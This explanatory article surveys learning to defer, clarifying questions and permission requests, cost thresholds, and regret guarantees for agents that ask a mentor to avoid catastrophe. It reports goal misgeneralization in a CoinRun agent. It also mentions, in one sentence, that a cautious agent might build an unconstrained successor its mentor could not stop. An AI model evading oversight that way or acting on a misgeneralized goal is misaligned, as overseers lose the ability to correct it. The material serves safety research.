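# Learning to Defer and Asking Clarifying Questions in Practical Machine Learning Systems

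## Deferring, asking and the cost of being wrong

A standard machine learning model returns an answer for every input, even when it is likely to be wrong. Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that lets a model pass a case to an expert, usually a person but sometimes a stronger model, who decides instead. A related line of research concerns systems that stop to ask users what they want, or whether the system may go ahead. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) traces this research back to office software of the late 1990s. It now deals largely with AI agents, meaning language models that send emails, edit files and place orders on someone's behalf. With both deferring and asking, the designer has to weigh the burden of an interruption against the harm of the mistake it might prevent.

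*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons a model can be unreliable on an input, ambiguity and novelty. An input is ambiguous when the available information does not settle the answer, or when the model is too simple to capture the pattern. More training data may not help in either case. An input is novel when it is unlike anything in the training data. A model that can decline to answer needs to be scored on both its accuracy on the cases it answers and its coverage, the share of cases it answers, because it is easy to raise either score by lowering the other.

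### A decision, a fact or consent

In deferral, a person makes the decision. Content moderation is a familiar example. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes how Facebook and other platforms use an algorithm to filter posts that are easily recognised as inappropriate, while human moderators screen the rest. The moderator's decision becomes the system's output, and the model has no further role in the case.

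A system asks a clarifying question to learn what the user wants, then continues the work itself. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft research prototype that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing.

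A permission request asks for consent to a specific action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when AI agents should check with their users, includes a case where a user tells an agent to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. The agent can reasonably move a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days. It should ask permission before deleting the file permanently, even though it knows which file to delete. If the folder held two files with the same name, the agent might also need to ask a clarifying question about which one the user meant.

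A user's consent changes what the system is allowed to do, so it is more than another fact about what the user wants. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a design for customer-service agents, treats a customer's reason for a cancellation as information, not authorisation. The system must still display the exact action, and the customer's confirmation covers that action once. If the action changes, the system has to ask again. In practice, people don't draw these distinctions consistently. When three annotators labelled Pochampally's 156 scenarios, their agreement on whether the agent should act at all was 0.54 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. It fell to 0.44 when they also had to choose between asking permission, requesting a missing fact and refusing.

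Whether a model hands over the whole decision or asks for a single fact also affects accuracy. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) considers a model that reads a patient's vital signs and a doctor who has heard the patient's history. If the model defers, the doctor's answer replaces its own, and whatever the vital signs revealed is lost. In the extreme case, where the diagnosis depends on how the two pieces of information combine, each party alone may do no better than chance, while a model given both would always be right. This makes deferral a poor choice when the relevant knowledge is split between the model and the expert, though it is the natural choice when the expert already has all of it.

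### Chow's rule and the price of a review

C. K. Chow developed the basic cost comparison in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and returned to it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Under Chow's rule, a system declines to answer whenever the probability of its most likely answer falls below a threshold set by the costs of declining and of making an error. If declining costs a fifth as much as an error, as in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the system should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

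Chow's rule assigns the same loss to every rejected case, ignoring that whoever then decides the case may be wrong. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer to fix this, and proved that rejection is the special case in which the human's expected loss is the same on every input. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give the resulting rule, under which an already trained model defers when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the penalty for consulting the expert.

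Suppose that an error costs 10, a review costs 1, and the human reviewer is right 95% of the time. A system that acts with confidence p, meaning that its answer has probability p of being right, expects to pay 10(1 − p). Deferring costs 1 for the review plus 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 for the reviewer's own mistakes, or 1.5 in all. The two costs are equal when 1 − p = 0.15, so the system should defer below p = 0.85. An infallible reviewer would put the threshold at 0.90. Writing E for the cost of an error, R for the cost of a review and q for the human's accuracy, the rule is to defer when

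p < q − R/E.

A batch of 100 cases might contain 80 on which the model is 95% likely to be right and 20 on which it is only 60% likely to be right. Acting on all of them leads to 12 expected errors and an expected cost of 120. Deferring all of them has an expected cost of 150. Deferring only the 20 hard cases brings the total to 70, made up of 40 for the cases the system keeps and 30 for those it defers. Deferring everything has the highest cost of the three policies and is no more accurate here than selective deferral, since both leave five expected errors.

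The threshold moves with the human's accuracy and with the cost of an error:

| Situation | Cost of an error | Human accuracy | Cost of deferring | Defer below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 95% | 1.5 | 0.85 |
| Less accurate human | 10 | 80% | 3 | 0.70 |
| Error easy to undo | 2 | 95% | 1.1 | 0.45 |
| Error impossible to undo | 1,000 | 95% | 51 | 0.949 |

With a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, a model with 75% confidence should keep the case. The 80% should be the reviewer's accuracy on this kind of case, which may be far from their average. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that is bad at detecting an unpigmented form of melanoma, working with a doctor who is even worse at it. The model has good reason to be uncertain about these cases, but passing them to the doctor makes the outcome worse.

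When an error is easy to undo, the threshold drops to 0.45. The likelier answer to a yes-or-no question always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the system would never defer on one. An irreversible error raises the threshold only to 0.95, because the reviewer's own mistakes now cost 1,000 as well. Higher stakes alone cannot justify handing a decision to someone less reliable than the system. If the reviewer can fall back on something reversible, such as the Trash, their mistakes might cost only 10 while the system's still cost 1,000. Deferring then costs 1.5 again, and the system should defer at any confidence below 0.9985. Much of the value of human review in high-stakes settings may therefore come from the reviewer's safer options, more than from better judgement.

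Horvitz applied the same reasoning to clarifying questions, with doing nothing as a further option. We can illustrate this with invented values for LookOut's choices. Opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wanted it and 0 if not, doing nothing is worth 0 if the user wanted the calendar and 1 if not, and asking is worth 0.8 either way because it always takes a little attention. The system should then do nothing when the probability that the user wants the calendar is below 0.2, ask between 0.2 and 0.8, and open the calendar above 0.8. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more damage when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting, while a user in a hurry loses more from inaction, which lowers it.

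Permission is harder to include in this calculation. An agent might be 99% sure that its user would agree to a deletion and still not have the user's permission. A designer can add a separate cost for acting without authority, but Chow's rule does not help determine how large that cost should be.

### When stated confidence is wrong

The discussion so far treats p as the true probability of being right, but a real system has only an estimate. The system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.9, 90 should be correct (*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, 2024). If only 70 are, a system using the 0.85 threshold will still act on all 100, at a total cost of 300, when deferring them would have cost 150. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed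 that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors.

The problem is more serious for some models than for others. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the neural networks of the time were more accurate than their predecessors but worse calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some newer families were both accurate and well calibrated. The cost rule also doesn't need an exact estimate. With a threshold of 0.85, the decision is the same whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96, so errors in the estimate matter only when they move a case across the threshold.

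Good calibration is not enough either. In the batch of 100 cases above, the model is right 88 times. A system that reported a confidence of 0.88 on every case would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would never fall below 0.85, and its total cost would be 120 instead of 70. To defer well, a system needs confidence that both matches the overall success rate and separates hard cases from easy ones.

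### Regret and how fast it grows

Regret measures how much worse a learner does than a stated standard over the whole time it learns. On that batch, always acting costs 120 and the 0.85 rule costs 70, so a system that always acts has a regret of 50 against the rule. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes the classical standard, which is the best single action in hindsight. Always deferring costs 150, so always acting is the best single action here, and the same system has zero regret by that standard. In the theory of agents that ask for help, the standard is often a mentor, an expert who when asked shows the action they would take. Low regret then means doing nearly as well as the mentor, however good or bad the mentor is.

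Theorists care most about how regret grows. If a system loses 0.1 at every step, its regret grows linearly, reaching 1,000 after 10,000 steps and 100,000 after a million. Sublinear regret grows more slowly. If it equals the square root of the number of steps, it is 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, so the average loss per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The number of questions a system asks can also grow sublinearly. A system that asks 1,000 times in a million steps, and ever more rarely after that, needs less and less supervision.

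In the square-root example, the total loss keeps rising even as the average falls. That is tolerable when the losses are misfiled emails, but not when one unit of loss is a death. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that aiming for sublinear regret means implicitly assuming that no single mistake is irreparable. They hold their own agent to a stricter target, under which the total regret must shrink towards zero.

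### Cases the system never asks about

A system could correct its confidence by comparing its answers with the right ones, but under selective feedback it learns the right answer only for the cases it deferred or asked about. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model in this position. The model's confidence might be the number of its repeated attempts that agree, and only expert review shows how often answers at each level of agreement are correct.

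Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on one type of case, and the system sends the first five such cases for review. The model has about a one in six chance of getting all five right. Its measured accuracy would then be 100%, above the 0.85 threshold, so the system would stop deferring these cases. Experts would no longer review them, so the estimate would never change. The system would lose an average of 3 per case, compared with 1.5 if it deferred, and its regret would grow by 1.5 per case indefinitely.

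Underestimating the model's accuracy because of a few unlucky early cases does much less harm than overestimating it. If the model is right 95% of the time but errs on two of the first five cases, its measured accuracy is 60%, so the system keeps deferring. Each review provides another correct answer to check the model against, and the estimate climbs back towards 95%. If the system overestimates the model's accuracy, it stops deferring and no longer collects the answers that would reveal the mistake.

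Lending has the same problem in reverse. A bank sees whether a customer repays only if it grants the loan, so wrong rejections persist, as Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*. They make the lender's model optimistic about uncertain applicants, which favours granting the loan and learning from the outcome. Saketos and colleagues also favour the choice that produces an answer to learn from, by making their system pessimistic about the language model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists school admissions, hiring, healthcare and criminal justice among the other areas where outcomes appear only for the people a decision-maker accepts.

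Some systems can be checked without consulting anyone. For example, a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand can later be compared with the actual figure. When the correct answer doesn't become available on its own, someone has to do extra work to find it. In the example above, the system could send the reviewer one in every hundred of the cases it now keeps. After 3,000 such cases, the thirty reviews would reveal about nine errors, compared with the one or two expected from a model that is right 95% of the time.

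## Regret guarantees for agents that can ask a mentor

Spot checks reveal a system's errors only after it has made them. That is good enough when an error in one case doesn't affect the next, but not when an error ruins everything that follows. Most of learning theory assumes that such ruinous errors can't happen. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, explain the reason for this assumption with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one that leads to high reward forever and one that leads to low reward forever, and it has no way to tell which is which.

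### Why ordinary guarantees assume recoverable mistakes

If Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, an agent that guesses loses an average of 0.5 per step. Its regret is linear, and later learning can't reduce it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates this with two mirror-image environments. The action that is safe in one leads to a trap in the other, so every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of them.

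The usual guarantees avoid this problem in several ways. Some assume that the agent returns to the start after each episode, or that it can reach every state from every other. Others measure regret from the agent's current state, so an agent in Hell counts as a success because all its remaining actions are equally good. In the simplest online prediction problems, the agent's actions don't affect what it faces next. Algorithms built on these assumptions typically explore by trying everything. Kosoy points out that in sufficiently general environments they eventually enter every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for a spacecraft or a surgical robot that designers can't train reliably in simulation.

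A mentor who knows the way to Heaven solves the problem by answering one question. In a larger world, the agent faces many such choices, and it is hard to ask about enough of them without asking all the time.

### Payoffs as chances of avoiding catastrophe

In the 2024 model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent sees an input at each step, such as a patient's record, and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, whose action takes effect instead. The payoff μ(x, a) is the probability that action a on input x avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs over all T steps is the probability of avoiding catastrophe. Regret is this probability for the mentor minus this probability for the agent. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04.

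An average payoff would hide the danger of small, repeated risks. An agent that runs a 0.1% risk at every step has an average payoff of 0.999, but its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is only 37%, and its chance of surviving 10,000 is below 0.01%. The stricter target is therefore for total regret to shrink towards zero as the number of steps, T, grows. This target compares runs of different lengths, since harm can only accumulate within a single run. An agent that will run for a million steps has to be more careful at each step than one that will run for a thousand, so the algorithm sets its level of caution according to T.

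The agent never observes payoffs, because in practice one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions. Since payoffs can't influence the agent's behaviour, any guarantee holds simultaneously for all payoff functions that meet the model's assumptions.

The guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if no almost-always-safe mentor exists for it.

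### Local generalization

The agent will rarely see exactly the same input twice, so it needs some reason to think that an old answer applies to a new case. Local generalization provides one. Write m(x) for the mentor's action on input x. The assumption is that for some constant L, and for any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The left side is how much the risk of catastrophe in situation x changes if the agent does what the mentor would do in situation x′ instead of what the mentor would do in x. The right side is the distance between the two situations, multiplied by L. If L is 0.5 and the situations are 0.02 apart, using the mentor's action from x′ adds at most one percentage point to the risk. The assumption allows the mentor to act differently in the two situations, but it requires both actions to be about equally safe near the boundary where the mentor's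 choice changes.

Whether this assumption is plausible depends on how the system represents its inputs. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped for anything over 3 mm, a representation that recorded only size would violate the assumption, while one that placed the two spots far apart could satisfy it. The agent doesn't need to know L or the right representation, but it does need an exact measure of how far a new input is from earlier ones. This amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

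Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, even on familiar inputs, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this with a sublinear number of questions, even when the mentor's policy is easy to learn by ordinary standards.

### How too few questions lead to catastrophe

Local generalization is not enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm whose number of questions grows sublinearly in T, the worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows. This means there are problems where the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause it. The result holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

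The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into f equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is safe there. The safe action has a payoff of 1 throughout. The other action's payoff is also 1 at the section's edges, but falls to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are harmless at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The agent therefore learns nothing about neighbouring sections by asking about one, and can only guess in any section where it hasn't asked.

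If there are few sections, the agent can ask about all of them. If there are as many sections as steps, the dips are too shallow to matter much, and with L = 1 an agent that was wrong every time would still survive with a probability of about 61%. The proof therefore sets the number of sections to the geometric mean of the number of questions and the number of steps.

Suppose L = 1 and the agent asks 10,000 questions in a million steps, which gives 100,000 sections. It can ask about at most a tenth of them. It guesses wrong on about 45% of all steps, and each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 400,000. Its chance of survival is therefore about 32%. If the number of questions grows as T^(2/3), the agent will ask 100 million of them in a trillion steps. Each wrong guess is then far less dangerous, but there are so many that the agent's chance of survival falls to about four in a million.

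### Limiting what the mentor's policy can be

This construction relies on a mentor whose policy can be arbitrarily complex. Ordinary online learning is also impossible when the right answers follow no pattern, and theorists make it possible by restricting the rules that can generate the answers. Plaut and colleagues do the same by assuming that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and meets one of two conditions.

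One condition is that the policy class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are smoothed. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs on which its policies can produce every possible combination of two actions. For example, policies of the form "treat the patient if the reading is above some cutoff" have a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff treats the patient with the lower of two readings but not the one with the higher. But an adversary who chooses each input can still keep the learner uncertain indefinitely by picking readings between the highest one known to be below the cutoff and the lowest one known to be above it. Smoothing prevents this by letting the adversary choose only a probability distribution for the next input, which can give no region more than 1/σ times its probability under a uniform distribution. As the gap around the cutoff narrows, fewer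 inputs can fall into it.

The alternative is to assume that the policy class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right. The inputs then need no smoothing, but fewer classes qualify. For example, the class of cutoffs on the interval from 0 to 1 has an infinite Littlestone dimension because the adversary can use the trick above.

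The proof uses each condition to replace an infinite class of policies with a finite list. If the VC dimension is d, a list of at most (41/ε)^d policies contains, for every policy in the class, one that differs from it on at most a fraction ε of uniformly drawn inputs. Smoothing keeps the actual inputs from concentrating where the two policies differ. If the Littlestone dimension is d, a list of at most (eT/d)^d policies contains one that matches the mentor exactly on the inputs that occur.

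### How the algorithm decides when to ask

The agent runs a version of Hedge, a standard online learning method that gives each policy on the list a weight and lowers the weights of policies that make mistakes. Each step goes as follows:

1. With a small fixed probability, the agent asks the mentor. It compares the mentor's action with what each policy on the list would have done, and lowers the weights of those that got it wrong.
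2. If it doesn't ask, it draws a policy at random, favouring those with higher weights, and considers the action this policy proposes.
3. It looks through its record for the nearest earlier input on which the mentor took that same action. If the distance is more than ε^(1/n), where n is the number of dimensions of the input, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and adds it to the record.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

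The random questions prevent selective feedback. The agent also asks them about familiar inputs, so a policy that is wrong on those inputs will lose weight.

The distance check counts only inputs on which the mentor took the action the agent is considering. If the agent is considering sending a patient home, a similar patient whom the mentor admitted to hospital doesn't count. So whenever the agent acts alone, the mentor has taken the same action on an input no more than ε^(1/n) away. By local generalization, that action is at most L · ε^(1/n) worse than the mentor's own choice.

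The bound on regret comes from multiplying the number of mistakes by the cost of each. Hedge keeps the number of steps on which the agent's proposed action differs from the mentor's to the order of (d/σ) · T · ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The distance check limits the cost of any one of them. Plaut and colleagues then show that the gap between the two survival probabilities is never larger than the sum of the losses at the individual steps. A smaller ε reduces both the number and the cost of mistakes, but requires more questions. With ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)), the expected totals are at most of the following order:

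Regret: (dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T

Questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) · log T + Dⁿ)

Here D is the largest distance between any two inputs, and σ drops out under the Littlestone condition. For one-dimensional inputs, ignoring logarithms, the number of mistakes grows as T^(1/3) but the regret from each shrinks as T^(−2/3), so total regret shrinks as T^(−1/3). The number of questions grows as T^(5/6) in one dimension and as T^(41/42) in ten, which is almost as fast as T.

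Bounding the number of questions took a new argument because inputs in the agent's record can lie close together. The check ignores inputs on which the mentor took a different action from the one Hedge proposes, so when Hedge proposes the wrong action, the agent may ask about an input right next to one already in its record. The proof counts these questions among Hedge's mistakes, which it has already bounded. It bounds the remaining questions separately for each action. Within each of these groups, the inputs lie at least ε^(1/n) apart, so only a limited number fit into the space.

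### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, and the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. A useful agent also has tasks to complete, and its actions affect the inputs it sees next. The standard model for this setting is a Markov decision process, in which each action earns a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues define regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state and comparing their total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the regret is T − 1.

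Three reductions extend the guarantee to this setting, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. The first takes any algorithm that is told the right answer after every step, and tells it the answer only on randomly chosen steps, when the agent asks. If the agent asks k times on average over T steps, its regret is at most T/k times what the original algorithm would incur over k steps. The second reduction adds the distance check and works with any suitable algorithm, so Hedge is no longer essential. If the algorithm's proposals differ from the mentor's R times and the check allows a distance of at most r, the total harm is at most L · r · R.

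The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and proves that an agent that avoids catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, with regret at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe model. The proof needs the catastrophe guarantee to hold for every admissible payoff function at once, because an agent that avoids only one particular kind of catastrophe can still be useless. Some of these payoff functions measure how an action changes the chances of reaching certain states, whether or not those states are dangerous. Low regret on all of them means that the agent ends up in much the same states as the mentor would. The proof therefore splits the agent's shortfall in reward into a part from being in worse states than the mentor would be in and a part from choosing worse actions in the states it reaches.

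The resulting bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), or T^(3/4) in one dimension, up to logarithmic factors. This growth is sublinear, but in the catastrophe model total regret does not grow. The regret bound still limits how often the agent can fall into a trap. If the mentor is optimal and a trap removes a fixed share of the total reward, the probability of falling into one must shrink at least as fast as T^(−1/4) in one dimension, again up to logarithmic factors.

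Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only a finite number of states, where an agent with enough time can ask about every one. Plaut and colleagues believe their guarantee is the first to cover an infinite number. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because building the list of policies takes too much computation.

### Agents that weigh hypotheses about the world

A Bayesian agent can also judge what it doesn't know without measuring distances. It assigns a probability to each hypothesis about how the world works and updates these probabilities as it learns. It asks the mentor when an action is safe under some of the hypotheses it still considers plausible but unsafe under others.

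Kosoy gives the agent a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor's behaviour. The mentor must be "sane", meaning that they never take an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state they have at least a small probability of taking the best action. Seeing the mentor take an action therefore proves that it is safe in that state. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities, and for a while follows the plan that would be best if it were true. If the mentor would never take the next planned action under at least one remaining hypothesis, the agent asks the mentor. It discards hypotheses that become too improbable, because they could otherwise keep it asking.

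The agent asks only when its hypotheses disagree, so it can expect to learn something from each answer. Its initial uncertainty over N hypotheses is ln N, which limits how many informative answers it can receive. If the agent cares about roughly the next H steps, regret grows as H^(3/4) and the number of questions as H^(1/4).

Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, whereas Plaut and colleagues measure it against the mentor. Given enough time, Kosoy's agent would learn to act optimally even if the mentor took the best action only one time in a hundred and otherwise made safe but mediocre choices. The guarantee covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the worst-case regret bound grows roughly as N^(3/2).

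*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) removes the limit on states. Its agent considers an infinite list of world-models, which can include essentially any environment that a computer could simulate. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It asks the mentor when the result exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin, or when its own worst case is zero.

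Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety result is that, with β close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before, even if its designers could not have described the event in advance.

The proof considers a model identical to the true world except that all rewards drop to zero once the event occurs. Until then, both make the same predictions, so no evidence can count against the model. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, and any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero. The agent then either finds another plan or asks the mentor. The mentor doesn't need to recognise the danger, as long as they would not cause the event themselves.

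The required β depends on the probability the agent initially gives to the doctored copy. The agent's chance of ever causing the event first is at most (1 − β) divided by that probability. If the copy starts at one in a million, guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while at the beginning can help, because the evidence raises the probability of both the true world and its copy.

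The performance guarantee gives no convergence rate, so the agent could take arbitrarily long to catch up with the mentor. It also compares the two from the agent's current state, so an agent already in Hell would satisfy it, and protection against Hell has to come from the safety result.

### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) obtains similar caution from a simpler design and also gives a regret rate. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes they could be as low as −L, for some large L. After a long period of good rewards, it has little more to gain and much to lose, so it is wary of anything new.

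At each step the agent calculates the highest value it can expect from acting on its own. If this is −1 or less, a mentor takes over for that step. Suppose the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L at every step from now on. Since the best alternative is worth 1, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. With L = 999, a q of 0.2% is enough for a mentor to take over. The agent also sometimes lets a randomly chosen mentor take over for a period, to learn from strategies it would not have tried. The probability of starting such a period is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million.

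The agent matches or outperforms its best mentor on all but a number of steps that grows barely faster than T^(2/3). The expected number of safety handovers is bounded however long the agent runs. As with Cohen and Hutter's agent, the comparison starts from the agent's own position, so it doesn't account for how earlier errors affected that position.

Ebtekar and Cohen's safety guarantee covers events that a computer program can recognise from the record of what has happened. If the shortest such program is K bits long and L is at least 2^(K+C), where C is a constant, the agent will never cause the event on its own initiative before a mentor has. Each extra bit in the program therefore doubles the required L. Doubling L also doubles the limit on safety handovers, so guarding against more complicated events may mean more interruptions.

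No computer can run this agent exactly, because it weighs every computable environment. It also can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may avoid harmless achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

### Abstaining without a mentor

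*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that has no mentor to ask. At each step, the agent can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to a policy that it learned beforehand. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the agent learns only when it commits. The policy works well on familiar inputs, which the model places around a central point, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

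An agent needs some caution, because one that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret if very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite. But caution isn't always enough to keep regret low. Suppose L = 1 and the agent faces 1,000 inputs, all at a distance of 1,000. If committing would gain 1 each time, always abstaining forgoes 1,000 in total. If committing would lose 999 each time, trying it even once is nearly as bad. The agent can't find out which is true without taking that risk, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

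Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains on every input further than ln T from the centre. It divides the region inside that radius into small cubes and commits in each one until the results show that doing so is harmful. Its regret has two parts. The first comes mainly from learning inside the region and grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. The second is T times the probability of an input outside the region, where the agent may be missing rewards by abstaining. The total is sublinear for inputs drawn independently from any fixed distribution.

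This model treats a disaster as a very large loss, but any finite loss matters little over a long enough run. A loss of 1,000 would ruin a run of 1,000 steps but hardly matter over a billion. The trusted region therefore expands as T grows, so an agent with a longer run tries riskier inputs. In the catastrophe model, however, nothing makes up for a disaster, so an agent with a longer run must be more cautious at every step.

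## Recognising unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm relies on an exact measure of distance between inputs, which a trained neural network doesn't provide. Designers instead use numbers the network already computes, or train a second model to flag problematic inputs. These substitutes detect signs that often accompany unfamiliar inputs, such as uncertain or conflicting predictions, so they fail when an unfamiliar input doesn't produce those signs.

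### Signals in trained systems

The signal that takes the least computation is the network's own output. A network that chooses among actions computes a raw score, called a logit, for each one and converts the scores into probabilities. The agent can ask for help when the highest probability is low or the entropy is high. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread across the actions. With four actions, it is 2 bits if each has a probability of 0.25, and about 0.24 bits if one has 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each.

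High entropy can be harmless. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) points out that there are several good ways to grasp a cup, and a robot that is uncertain which one to use doesn't need help. Low entropy can also be misleading, because a network that always moved right in training may give that action the same high probability in a situation where it is a mistake.

Another signal is an input's distance from familiar inputs in a learned representation, the list of numbers that a network's inner layers compute from an input. Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector, trains a network to pack the representations of familiar inputs into the smallest possible sphere, then scores a new input by its distance from the centre. This approach is limited because a network tends to keep only the information that helped it during training. Two inputs that differ only in something the network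 discards have the same representation, so the distance between them is zero.

Both signals are forms of out-of-distribution detection, which aims to recognise inputs unlike the training data. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes two other groups of methods. Reconstruction methods rebuild the input and treat a large error as a sign of novelty, so they can miss a familiar object in an unfamiliar place. Generative methods train the network on artificial outliers they create, which helps only if real unfamiliar inputs resemble them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that detectors using features or logits test for atypical features or unconfident predictions. Neither is the same as coming from a different distribution, so tuning the detector cannot remove every error.

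An ensemble is a group of models, or one model run with several prompts, and a system can ask for help when the members disagree. This method fails when the members make the same mistake. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) ran a language model with 20 different prompts. In some scenarios it never chose the right option, so the ensemble gave that option a probability of zero, despite using 20 times the computation. Using models from different companies doesn't remove the problem. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six companies' models the same 41 questions about financial documents, and they tended to fail on the same ones. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.43, or 0.21 after a provisional regrading.

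With a language model, the system can also estimate confidence by asking the model for a percentage, or by sampling several answers and counting how many agree. The percentage is generated text, so it may depend as much on the wording of the prompt as on what the model has learned. Sampling measures only consistency, and a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer.

Designers can also train a system to detect one particular danger. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to recognise states from which a robot can't recover, such as after it has pushed an object off the table. Every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible, so a person can find the first one in a 1,000-step recording by checking about ten states. On simulated object-handling tasks, the agent needed only around 100 interventions in 3 million steps. But the classifier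 can't learn this way about traps from which no one can reset the agent, because it learns from states in which the agent has already got stuck and a person has reset it.

### The agent that ignored the coin

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these signals in CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, so the agent could succeed by heading right. In the test levels the coin was placed randomly, and the agent tended to jump over it and keep going. The agent had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

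A second agent, trained on the test levels, acted as the expert and supplied an action whenever the first agent asked for help. Trinh and colleagues used the training levels to set the thresholds for asking. For example, the agent might ask whenever its highest action probability fell below the 20th percentile of the values recorded in training. The researchers ran each experiment on 1,000 levels and compared methods that asked equally often.

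All five signals from the action probabilities and logits improved the agent's performance compared with acting alone, even when it rarely asked for help, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Jumping over the coin hadn't made it uncertain, because it still had a clear learned behaviour to follow. That behaviour stopped applying only at the wall, where the training levels had always ended in a reward.

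Deep SVDD did better than the action signals when it used the agent's internal representation, but barely better with the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. Even the better version's requests had no visible connection to the coin. Asking at random did significantly better than the action signals and about as well as Deep SVDD. Random requests were spread throughout the level, so the expert could often steer the agent before it passed the coin. Much of the gain from asking therefore came from having the expert play some of the moves.

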